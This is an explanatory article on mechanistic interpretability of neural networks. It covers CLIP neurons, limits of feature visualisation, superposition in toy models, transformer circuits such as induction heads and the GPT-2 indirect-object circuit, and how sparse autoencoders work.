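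The thread's last large-scale pattern is weight banding, in which horizontal bands appear in the final layer's weights in several common vision models. The bands seem to be a side effect of pooling, in which these networks average each neuron's activations over all positions before classifying the image. Averaging discards information about where things are, and weights that differ from top to bottom can preserve some of it. When the researchers trained a network on photographs rotated by 90 degrees, the bands rotated too.

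### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The same team at OpenAI later studied CLIP, a newer kind of vision model that learns to match images from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the last convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side and reports neurons that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". In contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects faces hardly responds to drawn faces or to text.

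Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, leaving the other 6% unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. They estimated that about 4% of neurons respond mainly to a region of the world, including its place names, clothing and wildlife.

The researchers found a neuron for Donald Trump in every version of CLIP they examined. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The neuron was less active for people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Another neuron, for West and East African countries, activated most strongly for flags and country names. Its medium activations, which were much more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity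 of people in the picture, a pattern that the top examples alone would not have revealed.

The neurons that respond to writing also helped explain an error CLIP made. When someone wrote "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Such errors later fell considerably when CLIP was given more descriptive captions to choose from, which suggests that the writing had not erased the information about the object.

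### Can feature visualisations mislead?

In much of this work, researchers named neurons based on their feature visualisations, so a flaw in the technique could affect many results at once. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that the technique can be fooled. Visualisations begin as noise and rarely look like photographs, so a network can distinguish them from ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues added circuits to a network to exploit this difference. A neuron in the altered network behaved normally on photographs, but its visualisation showed an unrelated picture that the researchers had chosen.

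Nobody has shown that training produces such a trick by itself. But Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1 and found that visualisations and photographs of the same category produced quite different activations in much of the network. They also argued mathematically that, without further assumptions about a network, you can infer almost nothing about how a neuron responds to other inputs from the input that most excites it.

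Visualisations carry some information. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed people images for a neuron in InceptionV1 and asked them to predict which of two photographs would activate it more. People who had seen visualisations were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen strongly activating photographs were right 92% of the time.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used a similar test to compare nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, then almost a decade old, and some of the newer ones were harder. Larger models and more training data did not improve interpretability. The programme's success with InceptionV1 may well not extend to other networks. However, the test measures how well people can predict activations from a few images,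 and a long study of the weights might reveal more.

These criticisms weaken feature visualisation more than any of the other six arguments about curve detectors. It still shows that curves can excite the neurons, but it can't establish how the neurons respond to photographs. The criticisms don't affect the ImageNet examples, though these are correlations and leave 45% of one neuron's output in dispute. Drawn curves and rotated photographs provide the best evidence about what the neurons respond to, because they change the input in controlled ways and don't depend on visualisations.

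Arguments from the weights are only as reliable as the labels on the neurons those weights connect. This is a small problem for the inputs to the curve detectors, which researchers can trace back to the pixels, and a larger one for the neurons that use the curve detectors' output, which researchers studied much less. Writing the circuit by hand largely avoids the problem because it tests the proposed algorithm directly, but the learned neurons could still do something else as well.

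The evidence is weaker deeper in the network. Olah and colleagues noted that artificial images of dog heads take far more effort to make than those of curves, so the labels for deeper neurons depend more on visualisations and on the photographs that activate each neuron most.

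## Why would one neuron respond to unrelated things?

The neuron mentioned earlier that responds to both cats and cars is neuron 55 in module 4e of InceptionV1. Its feature visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues argued that it isn't detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share.

Polysemantic neurons like this one make it much harder to read circuits from weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 connections at once. For example, a positive weight from the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron might exist because car fronts are evidence of a taxi or because whiskers are evidence of a tabby cat, and the weight alone can't show which.

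*Zoom In* describes a case that suggests why such neurons form. Module 4c contains a neuron that seems to detect only cars, using windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next module, where Olah and colleagues expected another clean car detector, the car feature appeared to be spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so a failure to tell them apart could not explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons.

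Suppose one neuron outputs 3 for dogs facing left, another outputs 3 for dogs facing right, and both output 3 for cars. The activation vectors are then (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3). A later neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −3 outputs 3 for cars and 0 for either kind of dog. Another, with weights of 1 and −1, outputs 3 only for dogs facing left. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, but a photograph of two dogs facing opposite ways also produces (3, 3), so no later neuron can distinguish it from a car.

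This interpretation of the two examples was influential, though researchers revisited both of them in 2026, in work discussed later.

### More directions than neurons

A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The superposition hypothesis relies on this fact, because a network could store extra features along directions that overlap slightly. Two random directions of length 1 in such a layer typically have a dot product of about 0.04, positive or negative. If one feature is active at a strength of 1, anything that reads the other direction will pick up a false signal of about 0.04. This interference is small for one pair of features, but it adds up when many are active together.

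The hypothesis is hard to test in real networks because nobody has a list of their features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. When S is close to 1, the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a smaller number, m, and then recover the originals:

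h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, and column Wᵢ is that feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. The network adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, to get h. It then takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU. Written out for a single feature, the reading is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(|Wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

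The first term is the true signal and the sum is the interference from every other active feature. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance weights reflect the fact that some features matter more than others to what a real network does.

In one experiment, a network had five dimensions in which to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the final ReLU, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were, because in a linear network the interference from an extra feature always increases the loss at least as much as representing that feature reduces it. With the ReLU, the network still kept only the top five when features were dense, but as they became sparser, it began to store additional features in overlapping directions,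 starting with the less important ones.

### Dropping, sharing and dedicating

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or it can store both by giving them weights of 1 and −1. The dimension's value, h, is then positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. One ReLU reads h and another reads −h, so the network recovers each feature correctly when it is active alone, but the two cancel when both are active at the same strength.

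*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average errors in a simplified version where features are either 0 or 1 and each is active with probability p. Dropping one feature causes an error of 1 whenever it is active, so the average error is p. Sharing causes two such errors, but only when both features are active, so the average error is 2p². Sharing is therefore better when p is 0.1 (an average error of 0.02, against 0.1 for dropping), but worse when p is 0.8 (1.28, against 0.8).

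Whether two features should share a dimension also depends on their relative importance. Suppose p is 0.2 and the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, while sharing gives 1.1 × 0.04 = 0.044, so the network should drop it. If the second feature is instead ten times as important as the first, sharing gives a loss of 11 × 0.04 = 0.44 and dropping the first gives only 0.2, so the second should get the dimension to itself. If p falls to 0.05, sharing gives the lower loss in both cases.

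Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found the same three outcomes. The boundaries between the outcomes seemed sharp, and they compared them to phase changes such as water freezing. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind gave an exact solution for the case without biases, which showed that some of the changes are gradual. He also found a fourth outcome when both features are dense and important, in which the network gives them nearly the same weight and can't distinguish them.

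Researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, reproduced the basic results. The Redwood group also found that the phase diagram looks quite different when another function replaces ReLU, so the exact boundaries depend on the design of the toy model.

### Five features in two dimensions

For five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the best arrangement Elhage and colleagues found in two dimensions was a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and other pairs are 144 degrees apart. If the directions have length 1, their dot products are cos 72° = 0.31 and cos 144° = −0.81.

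Suppose only the first feature is active, at a strength of 1. Its reading is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and those for the two opposite features are −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the false readings on the neighbours but also lowers the correct reading to 0.69. The network can compensate by making the directions longer. If their length is 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, a feature with a strength of 1 again has a reading of 1, and its neighbours have readings of 0. However, a feature with a strength of 0.5 has a reading of only about 0.28. Training therefore has to balance removing false readings against preserving weak true ones.

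The scheme fails badly when two features that are not neighbours are active together. If the first and third features are active, with directions of length 1 and no bias, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The second feature, which lies between them and is absent, has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. With a bias of −0.31, the readings of both active features fall to zero, and only the absent one appears to be present.

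Sparsity makes such failures rare. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active on 2.3% of inputs. If each is active half the time, that rises to 81%.

Some pairs of features can be active together without error. If two neighbours are active, each has a reading of 1.31, and the bias of −0.31 brings both back to 1. The other three readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to 0.

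### Shapes and correlations

Larger toy models produced other regular shapes. To measure them, Elhage and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81², or about 2.5, so each feature gets 1/2.5 = 2/5 of a dimension, as expected when five features share two dimensions.

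In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for pairs of features in opposite directions, 2/3 for triangles, and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Many of the shapes are also solutions to a physics problem about how repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that it was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

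Most of these experiments used independent features, but real features often occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features always active together, the network put them at right angles if there was room, and close together if there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this record into 1,000 numbers or fewer. Related words clustered together, and the months of the year formed a circle. "Christmas" lay in a similar direction to "December", so the presence of one helped the network recover the other. Interference is useful here, much as it was for the neighbouring features in the pentagon.

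The clusters were clearest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. ReLU still removed false readings that the correlations didn't account for. Researchers had previously seen similar clusters and circles in language models, and the 2022 picture of features spreading out to reduce interference doesn't explain them. The regular shapes may therefore be a poor guide to real networks, even if superposition itself is common.

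### Computing in superposition

The networks described so far only had to store features and read them back. A useful layer also has to compute new features from old ones. A layer computes in superposition if it calculates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a network to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 features. They trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features. Each neuron responded to a single feature when the features were dense, but neurons began to respond to several when the features were sparse, and the network then computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features.

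Many neurons in these networks had one main feature and several weaker ones. Their strongest activations all suggested a single meaning, while their weaker activations were mixed. Researchers had reported the same pattern in language models.

The weights also showed a way to control interference. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature a and −½ for feature b, and output weights of ½ and 2 respectively. When a is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the output for a but also adds 4 to the output for b. When b is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the output for b and only ¼ to the output for a. Nearly all the interference therefore falls on b. A second neuron strongly inhibits the output for b whenever a is positive, making the total negative, and ReLU sets it to zero.

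*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), by Hänni and colleagues, describes a one-layer network that detects every pair of active features. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on a random subset of the features and a bias of −1, so it activates only when at least two of those features are present. The network checks for a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Other pairs sometimes activate the same neurons, but the errors stay small if few features are active.

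Computing features takes many more neurons than storing them, though. If only a few features are active at a time, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m′ features requires at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, that is about a thousand neurons for a million features. The result applies to networks that can be set up for any task in the class, so a network specialised for one task might need fewer.

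These constructions show what weights could do, but they don't show that training would produce such weights. In 2025 Braun and colleagues seemed to have a clear example of training doing so, a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 different inputs. Its loss was lower than a network could achieve by computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found another explanation in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. The network's residual stream carried a slightly scrambled copy of the inputs, which changed the task from computing ReLU(x) to computing, in effect, ReLU(x) + Mx. The matrix M mixes a little of each input into the outputs for the others, and the neurons could lower the loss by fitting this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed M, the advantage disappeared.

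A low loss was therefore not enough to show computation in superposition. But small networks can learn it if the loss function favours it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual stream and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of the square. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, which are nearly equal, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, so the fourth-power loss clearly favours handling both features moderately well.

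With squared errors, their network computed only half of the 100 features. With fourth powers, it computed all of them about equally well, though it systematically underestimated the outputs. It used five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for 10 to 12 features. To check that these sets of neurons identified the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the strongest output switched to the second feature. This is much better evidence than the loss alone because it tests the proposed mechanism directly.

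### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but Barez and colleagues point out that a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. They add that methods for extracting features can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

Alternatively, a layer may have enough neurons for its features but store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, so it looks polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

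Several features can also end up on one neuron by chance. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) trained networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same neuron for two features, and a training penalty encouraging sparse activations kept them together.

Finally, a neuron may compute something useful that people don't recognise as one thing. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to both and might call them polysemantic, even though the method needs x + y as a single quantity.

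The car circuit is more suggestive than a single polysemantic neuron, because the network had a clean car detector and then apparently mixed it with other features. But it doesn't show that the layer stores more features than it has neurons. To show that, researchers would have to identify the features, measure how much their directions overlap, and recover more of them than the layer has neurons.

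### From toy models to real networks

Superposition is straightforward to study in toy models, because the experimenters choose the features. Experiments with them have shown that superposition can arise through ordinary training, that sparse features and a nonlinear function encourage it, and that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can form in the same network.

Toy models can't show how common superposition is in real networks. The experimenters chose to give the toy data more sparse features than the network has dimensions. The toy network also has to reproduce its features, whereas a language model only has to predict text and may discard whatever doesn't help. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the geometry would. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody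 has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network is due to superposition rather than other causes.

If the hypothesis is right, networks should be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause errors, because an attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same one. In the toy models, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Results from larger networks are mixed. Shi and colleagues discuss one study in which the measurements were interpreted as evidence of less superposition in more robust networks, and another in which the estimated number of features sometimes rose with robustness. Both studies used indirect measures, so neither is conclusive.

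If superposition is common, one response is to train networks without it. In the toy models, penalizing the hidden activations prevents superposition but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large increase in language models, because many of their features are extremely rare. Some of these models contain information about people with only a modest public profile, including several of the paper's authors, who probably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one of them would almost never be active. The alternative is to train the network as usual and then search for the overlapping directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

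## How was the approach carried over to language models?

In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, where Chris Olah continued the study of circuits he had led at OpenAI. His colleagues there included Tom Brown, Ben Mann and Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-3. Shan Carter, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, had joined by 2023. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* began in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Elhage and colleagues tried to do for language models what the Distill thread had done for InceptionV1.

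Some methods used on image models, such as feature visualisation, did not work on language models. Feature visualisation relies on changing pixels slightly, and no slight change turns one word into another. Researchers therefore relied more on the passages that activate a neuron most, which provide only correlational evidence.

The connections were different too. In a convolutional network, the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative position. An attention head at the word "is" might read from the previous word in one sentence and from ten words back in another, so the weights alone don't show which positions it connects.

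The residual stream posed a further difficulty because, in theory, its individual entries have no special significance. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that some entries do behave unusually in practice. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts its step size separately for each weight. If so, the unusual behavior is a side effect of training and doesn't give the entries a meaning.

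But the stream also makes it easier to measure direct connections between components. Because every layer only adds to the stream, researchers can multiply one component's output weights by the input weights of any later component to get the strength of the direct connection between them.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four matrices of weights. Two of them, W_Q and W_K, turn the stream's vector x at each position into a "query" and a "key". The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j is a score for how relevant position j is to position i. A function called softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives a set of attention weights A that add up to 1. The other two matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues combined the four matrices into two products:

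score from i to j = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key circuit, W_QK, determines which tokens an attention head attends to, and the output-value circuit, W_OV, determines what information it copies from them. Researchers can study the two circuits separately.

Elhage and colleagues then simplified the transformer drastically by removing its MLP layers. They also ignored a rescaling step called layer normalisation. With one layer of attention, the whole model becomes a short sum. Let t be a token, W_E the matrix that looks up its vector, and W_U the matrix that turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The logits at position i are

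W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U Wʰ_OV W_E) tⱼ

where h runs over the heads, and each head's attention scores come from tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ Wʰ_QK W_E) tⱼ. Elhage and colleagues called this path expansion, because each term follows one path from an input token to the output. The first path skips the heads, so it can only use the current token to predict the next one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the others goes through one head, which looks back from the current token to an earlier one and changes the logits accordingly.

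The matrices in brackets have a row and a column for every token, so researchers can read their entries directly and use them to predict mistakes. Suppose a head helps the model complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its output-value circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their models.

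This account of a language model is unusually complete, but the model is very weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each of these matrices has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared understanding the model to understanding how to query a large database.

### Induction heads

With two layers, a head in the second can use the output of a head in the first. The most important example is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. After "pear lamp sock pear", it would predict "lamp", because "lamp" followed the first "pear".

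The model needs two heads for this. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head in the second layer then uses the current token, "pear", as its query and compares it with the information the first head copied to each position. If a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0, the result is as follows.

| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Score | Attention |
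|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pear | nothing | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | lamp | "pear" | 4 | 95% |
| 3 | sock | "lamp" | 0 | 2% |
| 4 | pear | "sock" | 0 | 2% |

The induction head attends almost entirely to "lamp", and its output-value circuit raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The attention score for position j depends on the product W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E, where W_OV^prev belongs to the previous-token head. The score must be high when the current token is the same as the one before position j. A one-layer model can't do this, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token.

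Elhage and colleagues tested the account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right positions. The weights also had the mathematical signs of matching and copying expected under the account. In 2023 Olah reported that a software error had hidden some of the connections between heads in the two-layer model. Two of its induction heads also used a head that attends to several previous tokens, so the circuit was somewhat more complicated than the minimal one.

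### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context. This improvement is called in-context learning, though the term can also mean learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this improvement by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. They proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models, and tested this on 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters.

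"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gave causal evidence for small models. Removing the induction heads from models without MLP layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. Removing them from models with MLP layers also reduced it, but the heads' share was harder to estimate because some of the learning could come from interactions between heads and MLP layers.

Olsson and colleagues also changed some one-layer and two-layer models so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, developed it, and two-layer models developed it earlier in training than usual.

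For large models, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period in which in-context learning jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 on Olsson and colleagues' measure. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. But Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of each large model and had not ablated its heads. They acknowledged that models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point, which would produce induction heads along with other useful mechanisms.

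They did find heads in their largest model that copied random sequences and also did something more abstract. One attended from a word in a translation to the corresponding place in the original. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on the kinds of words, and gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make the hypothesis more plausible for large models, but they don't show how much of the learning such heads account for. Researchers also didn't know why models form several induction heads, one of the questions behind *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a 2024 study of how these heads develop.

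### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit made of whole heads comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is the indirect object, "Mary". The model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other.

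Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the answer. They patched in each head's activations from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along chosen paths, so that they could see which later heads depended on it. They found a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Some induction heads do the same job.
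2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads read this record and change the queries of later heads so that they avoid "John" (the S stands for "subject").
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", look at the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Other heads were harder to explain, including two that reliably lowered the logit of the correct name. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. This complicates any method based on ablation, since removing an important component may have little effect.

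"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small by replacing the outputs of all the other attention heads with their averages over sentences with three names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, which the paper used to measure faithfulness. The paper also checked whether the circuit and the full model responded similarly when the same heads were removed from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, so the circuit was incomplete. The circuit also left out the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

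The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

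The name task is still a common test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). But the 87% score depends heavily on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024) repeated the test with small variations. The score fell when they used activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and rose when they cut individual connections between heads instead of replacing whole outputs. Cutting connections matches the proposed circuit more closely, yet in one such test the typical score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

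A circuit's score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. But if one calculates a percentage for each sentence first, the scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit and the model differ in many cases despite a good average.

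Part of the problem is that different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing the output with an average keeps that information and removes only the information about which name it should be. Miller and colleagues concluded that a circuit is only well defined once researchers specify the ablation. This weakens the claim that these 26 heads are *the* circuit for the task more than it weakens the descriptions of particular heads. For example, the evidence that name movers copy names includes a direct test of their output-value weights. The name movers reproduced the input name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

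Wang and colleagues' circuit is also coarser than those in *Zoom In*, because its parts are heads instead of features. It shows which heads pass information to each other, but often not how the heads represent it. Researchers later built circuits from learned features.

### The problem of MLP layers

Path expansion doesn't work on MLP layers, which contain about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its total input, so researchers can't multiply the weights on either side into one matrix. They first need to know what the neurons represent, but most of them seemed to be polysemantic.

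If superposition was the cause, a different design might discourage it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual function in MLP layers with SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of the neurons' inputs, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The function keeps a large value on one neuron but shrinks a pattern spread over many. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays about the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This favors networks that put each feature on its own neuron.

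Using SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after SoLU restored performance. However, it also rescales small activations, so features spread over many neurons could remain, in a form that was even harder to see. Elhage and colleagues took this as moderate evidence for superposition.

To compare the designs, some of the researchers looked at the text that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. The researchers found neurons for the German word "die", for text in the base64 encoding, and for numbers that count people.

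In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that is a difference of about five, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure because it ignores weaker activations, which are often more mixed. Anthropic's team turned to extracting features from already trained models, though some researchers have since argued that ordinary MLP neurons are more readable than they seemed.

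## How does a sparse autoencoder work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct another model's activation vectors. Its hidden layer usually has many more entries, called latents, than the activation vector has, but only a few latents should be active on any one input. If the original model stores its features as overlapping directions, each latent should ideally match one of those directions.

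Before settling on this method, researchers at Anthropic tried again to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports that they even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues used a small example to explain why training can give a neuron more than one meaning. Suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on in only one context, the model gets that context right but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours a neuron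 with two meanings. An SAE works on a model that is already trained, and they expected its squared-error loss to avoid this problem.

### Encoding and decoding

Training an SAE involves four steps:

1. Run the model on a lot of text and collect the activation vectors x from one place, such as an MLP layer.
2. Encode each vector as a list of latent activations: f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc).
3. Decode the list to get a reconstruction of the vector: x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.
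4. Adjust the weights and biases by gradient descent to reduce the loss, L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

Training an SAE doesn't change the model being studied. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They ran it on 40 million passages, collected the activation vectors at 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. They then trained SAEs on 8 billion of these vectors.

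Each column of W_dec is a direction dᵢ in the model's activation space, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds the bias b_dec. The bias is the same for every input, so the latents only have to account for how a particular vector differs from it.

An ordinary autoencoder has a narrow hidden layer, which forces it to compress its input. An SAE has a wide hidden layer because, under the superposition hypothesis, there are more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The second term of the loss, the L1 penalty, constrains the SAE instead by adding λ to the loss for each unit of latent activation.

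Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, which researchers call L0. But that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly, and the penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. The directions must have a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

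### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two neurons and three features, whose directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose also that the SAE has learned these directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has no biases.

If the activation vector is 2d₁, its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds 2d₁ exactly.

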